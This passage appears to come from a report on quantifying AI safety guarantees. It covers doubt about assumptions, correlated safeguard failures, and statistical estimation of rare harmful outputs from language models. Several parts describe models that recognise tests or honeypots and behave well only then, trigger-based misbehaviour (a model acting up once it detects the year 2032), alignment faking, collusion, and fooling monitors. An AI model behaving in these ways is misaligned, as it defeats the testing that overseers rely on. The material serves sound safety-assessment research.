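Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned solution has a loss 0.001 higher per example than an aligned one but is simpler, with a λ lower by 50. With 100,000 examples, the misaligned solution's higher loss adds 100 to its score, while the aligned solution's greater complexity adds about 576 to its own. The Bayesian learner therefore strongly favours the misaligned solution. The aligned one becomes more probable only after about 670,000 examples.

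If the two solutions have exactly the same loss, more data of the same kind make the problem worse, because the complexity term keeps growing. That could happen in CoinRun, where the coin was always next to the wall during training and "go to the wall" may be the simpler rule. The developer would need examples that separate the two goals, such as levels with the coin somewhere else. To choose those examples, somebody has to think of the wrong goal first.

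The formula holds for Bayesian learners with large amounts of data. Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps and doesn't necessarily end at the most probable setting. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the connection between Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent as a hypothesis, although they report that the theory has helped guide experiments. Researchers can estimate λ for real networks. In small language models, they have found that training proceeds in stages, from common pairs of words through longer sequences to more complex patterns such as nested brackets. This fits the idea that networks learn simpler structures first, but these findings concern patterns in text and may not extend to how a network learns to be honest.

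AISI lists as an open problem whether measuring λ during training can predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. It also asks whether learning theory can detect that training has reached even a local minimum, a point where no small change to the parameters would improve the result. The debate safety argument needs an answer to this second question because its theorem applies only if training gets close enough to an equilibrium. To use singular learning theory there, a developer would have to estimate λ for both honest and dishonest debaters, and couldn't tell from λ alone which were honest.

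## Combining a guarantee with doubt about its assumptions

Checking a guarantee's assumptions seldom settles whether they all hold. The analyst ends up more confident in some than in others, and has to combine that confidence with the figure in the theorem to estimate the risk.

Let F mean that the system fails, and A mean that every assumption of the guarantee holds. Either A is true or it isn't, so the overall risk is the sum of two cases:

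P(F) = P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A).

The theorem limits only P(F | A), the conditional risk. The analyst has to find P(A) some other way, and also P(F | not A), the chance of failure when at least one assumption is false. Some invented figures show how much depends on these two numbers:

| Situation | Conditional risk | Chance that all assumptions hold | Chance of failure if they don't | Overall risk |
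|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10⁻⁶ | 95% | 10% | 0.5001% |
| Stronger theorem | 10⁻⁹ | 95% | 10% | 0.5000% |
| Better evidence for the assumptions | 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 10% | 0.1001% |
| Backup that works when they fail | 10⁻⁶ | 95% | 1% | 0.0501% |

At the starting point, almost all the risk comes from the 5% chance that an assumption is false. Making the theorem a thousand times stronger therefore barely reduces the risk, while raising P(A) to 99% removes four fifths of it.

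High values of P(A) are hard to reach when a theorem has many assumptions. If there are ten independent assumptions, each 98% likely to hold, P(A) is only about 82%. If the chance of failure is 10% when at least one assumption is false, the overall risk is 1.8%. For P(A) to reach 99%, each assumption would have to be 99.9% likely. Dependence between the assumptions can't push P(A) much below 82%, because the chance that at least one is false is never more than the sum of their individual chances of being false, which is 20%.

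### The particle collider case

The formula is a basic rule of probability, and Ord and colleagues used it in *Probing the Improbable* to show how much a hidden flaw in an argument can matter. Suppose the reported chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

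Some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States could produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put this risk below two in a billion per year of operation, based on the fact that stars survive even though cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere.

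The argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if it had not survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year. The case shows that P(not A) can be substantial even for a careful physics report, but it is no evidence that P(F | not A) was high.

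The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists published no probability of disaster, but one of them put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a risk people might accept. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows, P(F | not A) × P(not A), has to be below about one in seven million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low value without further argument.

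A physicist could reasonably reply that a gap in a safety argument doesn't create a way for a collider to destroy a planet. That reply is weaker for AI, because AI systems do fail when assumptions turn out to be false. For example, the agent in CoinRun ignored the coin as soon as researchers moved it.

Doubt about the assumptions can also lower a risk estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. It raises the estimate here only because the calculated risk is so small that nearly any alternative is higher. When the guaranteed figure is large, the correction makes little difference. For example, the best limit Lamb and colleagues proved for an AI judge's error rate was 16.9%. If there were a 5% chance that the assumptions were false, and the error rate in that case were 30%, the overall figure would be at most 17.6%.

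### What a proof still contributes

Someone who favours theory can accept all this and still want the proof. As Kosoy argued, a proof reduces the problem to becoming confident in its assumptions, so people know what to examine. Without a proof, the analyst has a single vague doubt about whether the system is safe.

The formula can also help an analyst decide which assumptions to investigate first. Suppose there is a 4% chance that some training labels are wrong, which would lead to failure 1% of the time, and a 1% chance that the system can send messages through an unmodelled channel, which would lead to failure half the time. The first doubt adds 0.04 percentage points to the risk and the second adds 0.5. The analyst should investigate the channel first, even though it is less likely to exist than the label errors.

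*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why it helps to state assumptions. A company claims that it can take its model offline within seven days of the start of a new type of cyberattack. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The total is seven days only if each stage begins as soon as the previous one ends. Once the company writes that assumption down, a reviewer can question whether it would hold over a weekend.

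But writing down the assumptions of a model doesn't reveal what the model omits, as the Bluetooth proof showed.

An analyst can estimate P(A) by multiplying the chances that the theory, the model and the calculations are sound, the three parts that Ord and colleagues distinguish. If those chances were, for illustration, 99%, 95% and 98%, P(A) would be about 92%. A computer-checked proof might raise the last value to nearly 100%, but that would raise P(A) only to about 94%.

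A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can help more. The black hole report gave three arguments: that black holes would evaporate; that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, which would make cosmic rays a good test of their danger; and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain stars. If two proofs of an AI system's safety each had an independent 5% chance of resting on a false assumption, the chance that both did would be only 0.25%, but it is difficult to show that the chances are independent.

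### Software that may be perfect

In one arrangement, engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that two components fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed the method after one of them helped assess the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. The plant has two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. Channel A runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this software had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on at most one demand in 1,000 (a demand is an occasion when the reactor has to shut down). Channel B is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a critical way.

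Let p be the probability that channel A fails on a demand, and q the probability that channel B is imperfect. The argument then has three steps:

1. Both channels can fail on a demand only if A fails on it and B is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B's perfection is a fixed fact about its design. Once p and q are known, a failure of A on one demand gives no further information about whether B is perfect.

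If A fails on a fraction p of demands and B is imperfect with probability q, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most p × q. For example, if p is 10⁻³ and q is 10⁻², that probability is at most 10⁻⁵.

This reasoning doesn't work for two ordinary channels, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose each channel fails on 1% of the hardest tenth of demands and never on the rest. Each has an overall failure rate of 10⁻³, but both fail together on 10⁻⁵ of demands, ten times the product of their failure rates. To calculate the joint failure rate, an assessor also has to know how much the demands that are hard for one channel overlap with those that are hard for the other.

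A possibly perfect channel also limits risk over a long period. If each demand had an independent 10⁻⁵ chance of failure, at least one failure in a million demands would be almost certain. With Littlewood and Rushby's arrangement, the chance of any joint failure is at most 1% over any number of demands, because a perfect channel B never fails.

In practice the assessors don't know p and q, and the same misunderstanding might raise both. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for causes of failure common to both channels, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. That doubles the total in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both p and q to 10⁻⁴ would make their product 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. British assessors often refuse to accept claimed failure probabilities below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, because they think some doubt about its basic requirements always remains.

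To apply the method to an AI system, a designer might treat the AI as channel A and a safeguard that can block its actions as channel B. Most current arrangements would not meet the conditions:

| Condition | AI system with a safeguard |
|---|---|
| Either channel can prevent the harm by itself | Possible if every action has to pass the safeguard and the AI has no other way to act |
| Channel B is simple enough that it might never fail | Possible for a short, verified program, but not for a neural network known to make mistakes |
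| Perfection means that no critical failure ever occurs, which is more than meeting a written specification | Plausible for a limit on voltage, but very hard for "harm to people" |
| Tests of channel A resemble real demands, and testers can recognise a failure | Doubtful if attackers choose the inputs, the model recognises tests, or its work is too hard to judge |
| Assessors can limit the chance of a common cause | Doubtful if both channels rely on the same definition of harm, or the AI can tamper with the safeguard |

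A machine that will not make any DNA sequence on a fixed list comes close to meeting the second condition but not the third, because it is perfect only for the sequences on that list. The last condition is also harder to meet for AI than for a reactor, because the software at Sizewell did not look for ways around the hard-wired channel.

Littlewood and Rushby think values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for well-assured software, but say there is no experience of estimating such probabilities. If testing or analysis finds any fault in channel B, the claim of perfection is false and the developers have to replace the channel.

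### Safeguards that fail together

AI companies increasingly rely on several imperfect safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on whether the safeguards' failures are correlated. Ten safeguards that each fail with a probability of 10% will all fail with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent, but with a probability of 10% if they always fail in the same circumstances.

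Most real cases lie somewhere between. If two safeguards each fail with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, they both fail with probability p² + ρ × p × (1 − p):

| Correlation | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 roughly doubles the risk for the weaker pair but multiplies it by 11 for the stronger pair. So wrongly assuming independence understates the risk by a larger factor when the safeguards are more reliable.

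Dung and Mai looked for common causes of failure in seven alignment techniques. They considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique, including sudden jumps in AI capability, models that pretend to be aligned, collusion between AI systems, and a cost so high that companies won't pay it. They then judged from the literature which conditions threaten which techniques.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker model's judgements are all techniques that companies can adopt cheaply, and they shared almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering, which changes patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, complemented each other much better. The only condition that clearly threatened both was that a model might carry over its alignment training to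 new situations in a dangerous way. It also threatened every other technique except Bengio's Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai expect to be expensive because it would probably be less capable than its rivals.

This is a theoretical analysis, and its authors call it exploratory. It is inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person divides a task among weaker AIs and then trains a stronger one on the result. The summary table lists the technique as free of problems with deception and collusion, but the text suggests it may have both. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which might fail for different reasons. Above all, it identifies shared weaknesses but doesn't estimate how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated. To calculate that correlation, somebody would have to estimate how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it.

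Experiments on other kinds of failure also give reason to expect dependence. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Nogueira and colleagues found a similar result with programs written by 12 AI models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

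Using models from different companies may not make their failures independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, an estimate based on today's correlations would be too optimistic for future systems.

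Separate devices can fail together if their designers made the same mistake about when to use them. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying to London lost power in two engines because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty. As Littlewood and Rushby describe it, two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The one in use was producing correct commands but couldn't send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both computers had failed. The designers' mistake about how to judge a computer's health therefore also disabled the backup.

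Adding more safeguards doesn't remove a common cause of failure. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for AI guardrails, states that however many layers developers add, they can't certify a joint failure probability below the probability of the common cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that defeats every layer, and that each layer otherwise fails independently 10% of the time. Two layers then fail together about 2% of the time, three about 1.1%, and ten about 1%.

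### Where the probability that the assumptions hold can come from

One way to estimate P(A) is to use the track record of similar arguments. Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide. The retraction rate in a large medical database was about 0.006%, but they estimated with a statistical model that it would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

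These rates concern published arguments in general. For an AI system, the relevant record would show how often the assumptions of similar theorems held for similar systems in use. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses experience with earlier, similar software in this way. No such record exists for frontier AI, and it isn't clear which earlier systems would count as similar.

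Another source is the system's own record. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, study how failure-free operation should change the probability that a program is perfect. Suppose an assessor is initially 90% sure that a program is perfect, and believes that an imperfect one would fail once in 1,000 demands. After 5,000 demands without a failure, Bayes' rule raises the probability of perfection to more than 99.9%. But if an imperfect program would fail only once in a million demands, the probability barely rises above 90%. The result depends heavily on the assumed failure rate, which the assessor may have no good reason to believe.

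*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs the evidence supports, considers every prior compatible with them instead of choosing one, and reports the worst result. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect and has no opinion about how often it fails if it isn't. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst prior is one in which an imperfect program fails about once in 1,000 demands, because a higher failure rate would probably have been noticed by then and a lower one would be less dangerous. With this prior, the chance of failure on the next demand is about four in 100,000.

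In this example, the method can't raise the probability that the program is perfect, because a program that fails once in a billion demands would pass the tests almost as easily. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when there is little other evidence and the tests may be correlated, a longer run of successes can reduce conservative confidence in the software. This is because a very long run without failures is what one would expect if the later tests largely repeated the first. An AI company that tests with thousands of similar prompts could have this problem.

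Many assumptions have no trials behind them, so someone has to judge them. Barrett and colleagues used language models as the experts in a Delphi process, in which panel members give estimates and then revise them. The process produced estimates of a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace a company's monitoring and a 19% chance that a model would scheme to avoid revealing its abilities. Over ten runs, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points.

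That makes the process reproducible, but the models could all be wrong in the same way. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models made forecasts on 568 questions whose answers were later known, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Averaging three forecasts whose errors are similar in size and have a correlation of 0.78 reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

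An analyst who can't defend a single value can give a range. If P(A) is between 80% and 99%, and the chance of failure when the assumptions are false is between 1% and 50%, the overall risk is between about 0.01% and 10%. That range may be too wide to settle whether to use the system, but giving only the midpoint would hide the uncertainty. The analyst can also work backwards from an acceptable risk, as Ord and colleagues did. If the acceptable risk is 0.1% and the chance of failure when the assumptions are false could be as high as 50%, P(A) has to be at least 99.8%. The analyst then has to judge whether the evidence could justify that much confidence.

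### The objection of false precision

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in the claim that a company could take its model offline within seven days. This small part of a safety case required seven probabilities. Multiplying illustrative values, some as low as 60%, gave a confidence of about 20%. Subtracting the total doubt from 100% gives a lower limit that holds even if the claims are dependent, but with these values the limit was zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%.

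A complete safety case is much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) reports an average of 370 elements in six published arguments, including 131 pieces of evidence and unresolved doubts. If the conclusion depended on all 131 and each were independently 99.9% certain to be sound, confidence in the conclusion would be about 88%. This gives companies an incentive to leave out some of their doubts, because doing so could raise their score.

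Diemert and Weber estimate that putting numbers on an argument of this size would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method, assuming about five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence. Five minutes may be enough to check whether somebody approved a document, but not to decide whether a human advisor will stay sane in situations nobody has seen.

Many safety engineers doubt that the resulting numbers mean much. In a study cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled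 experiment or a historical study.

The main reply is that people have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. In such cases the probabilities come from experts' qualitative judgements and are often imprecise and disputed. But launching the shuttle or releasing a model implies a judgement that the risk is low enough, even if nobody states a probability.

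This justifies making rough estimates, but not trusting them to several decimal places. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method Barrett and colleagues applied, recommend using its results mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. Such comparisons can be robust even when the numbers are poor. For example, if the chance of failure is 10% when the assumptions are false, improving a theorem's limit from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ can halve the overall risk only if P(A) is at least about 99.999%. Nobody has that much confidence in the assumptions about a frontier AI system, so an analyst can conclude, without a precise value of P(A), that the improvement would reduce the risk by less than half.

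## Estimating rare failures by testing and analysis

An analyst needs evidence about a system's behavior to estimate how likely it is to fail when a theorem's assumptions are false. Tests can provide some of that evidence, even if nobody understands why the system fails. But the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test a developer can feasibly run.

### Counting failures

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

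Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. A chatbot that answers in a second could answer three million questions in 35 days. The research agent in Buhl and colleagues' safety case works for 12 hours at a time, so the same number of trials would take about 4,100 years of running time. The developer could run many copies at once, but somebody has to check every result. If the checkers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. And if the developer retrains the system to fix a failure, the count of trials starts again from zero.

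Software engineers faced this problem before AI companies did. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method could establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures programmers find and fix, require far too much testing. Fault-tolerant software doesn't solve the problem either, because the usual calculation assumes that separately written programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on that assumption.

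Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they wrote the earlier paper because some critical systems were required to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

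A long record without failures is also weaker evidence about the future than one might expect. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees n trials without a failure, should assign only about a 50% probability to the next n trials being free of failures too.

### Making harmful answers more common

People query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare failures will happen in use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a short test can miss. It tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests, without any tricks to get around safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token, but to 74% at least once when 10,000 random answers were drawn for each request. For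 Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

An AI judge labelled the answers, and even rare mistakes matter in a test this large. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge's rate of false flags was considerably lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from it, and correct for the difference. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

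(its probability under the real model) ÷ (its probability under the unsafe model).

Suppose one in 10,000 of the real model's answers is harmful, and one in five of the unsafe model's is. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe model then contains about 100 harmful ones, with an average weight of 1/2,000. Adding up these weights and dividing by 500 gives about one in 10,000, the real model's rate.

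To make the unsafe version, the researchers take the average difference between the network's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add it to the network's activity while it writes. They also keep the unsafe version close to the real model, for example by letting the real model finish an answer that the unsafe one began. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

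In theory the estimate is right on average, but a particular set of samples can miss a whole category of harm. If half of the real model's harmful answers are of a kind the unsafe model hardly ever gives, 500 samples will probably contain none of them, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

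### Forecasting the worst query

Since queries differ so much, most of the risk may come from a few that never appeared in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous those few will be. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The method has four steps:

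1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each test query. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, the model's own token probabilities give p directly, even when it is tiny.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a high score is among the queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

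The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of about one in 160,000, and the worst of 1,000 has about one in 400, so −ln p falls from 12 to 6. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will produce the behaviour about 5% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 22%. The forecast is sensitive to the data. If the worst of 1,000 had a probability of one in 1,100 instead, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would be 9%.

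Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by factors of thousands. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

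They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 answers would contain a particular harmful sentence. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. In another experiment, they varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by about five percentage points on average. But the average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

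In all these experiments, the test queries came from the same source as the deployment queries, so the forecasts account for a larger number of queries but not for new kinds.

### Outputs that never appear in a test

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied much rarer events in much smaller models. The models had one, two or four layers, and the task was to estimate how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight types. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model runs, in which even an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would probably not occur.

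Two of the methods use importance sampling. One calculates which tokens at each position of the input raise the target's score, and samples those tokens more often. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

Wu and Hilton compare these with activation extrapolation, which needs no example of the rare output. The delivery company could use the same idea to estimate how often the north road floods. Suppose the road floods when rainfall and river level together exceed some limit, which has never happened in 1,000 days of records. Pairing each day's rainfall with every day's river level gives a million artificial days. If the road would have flooded on five of them, the estimated rate is five in a million. This calculation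 treats rainfall and river level as independent, but rain raises rivers, so the true rate is probably higher.

In the same way, the researchers split the network's last internal state into two parts and recombined the parts from different runs. From 65,000 runs they got about 4.3 billion artificial states and counted how many would produce the target token. They also tried a simpler version that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

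The table converts their squared errors on a logarithmic scale into typical errors:

| Method | Typical error, one-layer model | Typical error, four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, each position separately | Factor of 4.4 | Factor of 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | Factor of 6.1 | Factor of 5.3 |
| Recombined internal states | Factor of 7.1 | Factor of 9.3 |
| Bell curve fitted to scores | Factor of 11 | Factor of 12 |
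| Best single guess for all tokens | Factor of 13 | Factor of 14 |

Importance sampling did best, but these figures make every method look more accurate than it would be in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, partly because many were zero, and the adjustment used the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero. Recombining internal states avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

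Parulekar and Liu proposed a third approach, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. If one state in ten survives each round, six rounds reach a probability of one in a million. This method was the most accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombining internal states scored best because it tended to overestimate. A safety analyst might prefer that tendency, but it does not make the estimates upper bounds.

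All these experiments concern a single token, which a developer could simply block. The failures people worry about usually involve long answers or sequences of actions.

### Estimating behaviour from a network's weights

ARC's longer-term aim is to estimate a network's behavior from its weights, the numbers set by training, without running it. It hopes to do this with heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but can assume that two quantities are independent unless someone has found a connection between them.

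The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* gives the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can check all 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs to see whether any of them produces all zeros. But if each output is as good as random, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. This estimate is sensible, but a newly discovered pattern in SHA-256 could overturn it.

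Suppose a network gives a harmful answer only when two internal features are active together, and each is active on one input in 1,000. A heuristic argument that assumes the features are independent puts the probability of a harmful answer at one in a million. A proof that uses only those two rates can't guarantee a probability below one in 1,000, because the features might always be active together. If the features are in fact closely linked, the heuristic estimate could be too low by a factor of about 1,000.

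In 2025 the Alignment Research Center made mainly conceptual and theoretical progress. It had narrowed its goal to beating random sampling, and in May 2026 it reported success for a simple type of network in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The task was to estimate the average output of untrained MLPs with random weights when the inputs follow a bell curve.

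A single unit shows why calculation can be more accurate than sampling. Suppose the unit outputs its input when that input is positive, and zero otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. In later layers the inputs follow a bell curve only approximately, so the method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) passes a description of the whole distribution from layer to layer. This description contains averages, correlations and a series of corrections, called cumulants, for departures from the bell curve. Tracking more corrections makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

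For a network of fixed depth with n units per layer, they prove that the running time needed to reach a small error ε grows as n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem requires units whose response is a polynomial, and it bounds the average error over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for any particular network.

The experiments used networks of up to 256 units per layer. On a network with four hidden layers, or about 330,000 weights, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes coming within 30% of probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N while using about as much arithmetic as N samples. The programs often took longer to run than sampling because ARC hadn't optimised them for real hardware.

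These networks are tiny compared with a frontier model, but their lack of training may be a bigger problem than their size, because training creates structure that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the method also needs a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask ChatGPT, which follow no simple formula.

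Even an accurate estimator needs a definition of failure. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses a hypothetical automatic catastrophe detector to define failure, and acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that trials resemble deployment, but a developer can allow for limited differences. If no prompt is more than 100 times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most 100 times the rate in tests, by the same reasoning as for a quantilizer. Three million clean trials then support an upper bound of one failure in 10,000 uses. This bound doesn't hold if an attacker invents a prompt that the tests could never have included, as may happen.

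Models that recognise tests are a more serious threat. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and does so in a fraction r of the trials where it would otherwise fail. The bound then rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − r)n):

| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate that three million clean trials support |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
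| All | No limit |

Developers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but this count gives only a lower limit on r, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Averaging r over all tests could also be misleading. The announcement of ARC's estimation contest on AIcrowd argues that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots", staged opportunities to misbehave. If so, r could be close to 1 in those tests, even if the model seldom recognises ordinary ones.

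A model might also misbehave only after seeing a sign that no test could contain. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a distribution of inputs so broad that everything it could meet in deployment has some probability. If one in a billion of these inputs looked like real use in 2032, a model that always misbehaved then would have a failure rate of at least 10⁻⁹ on this distribution. Ruling that out by counting failures would take about three billion trials without a failure, which is why ARC wants to estimate the rate from the model's internals. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that a harmless model almost never met it by accident.

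### The smallest rate each method can support

| Method | Systems | Smallest rate so far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Any that developers can run often enough | About 3/n, or 10⁻⁶ after three million clean trials | A 95% upper bound, if trials resemble use |
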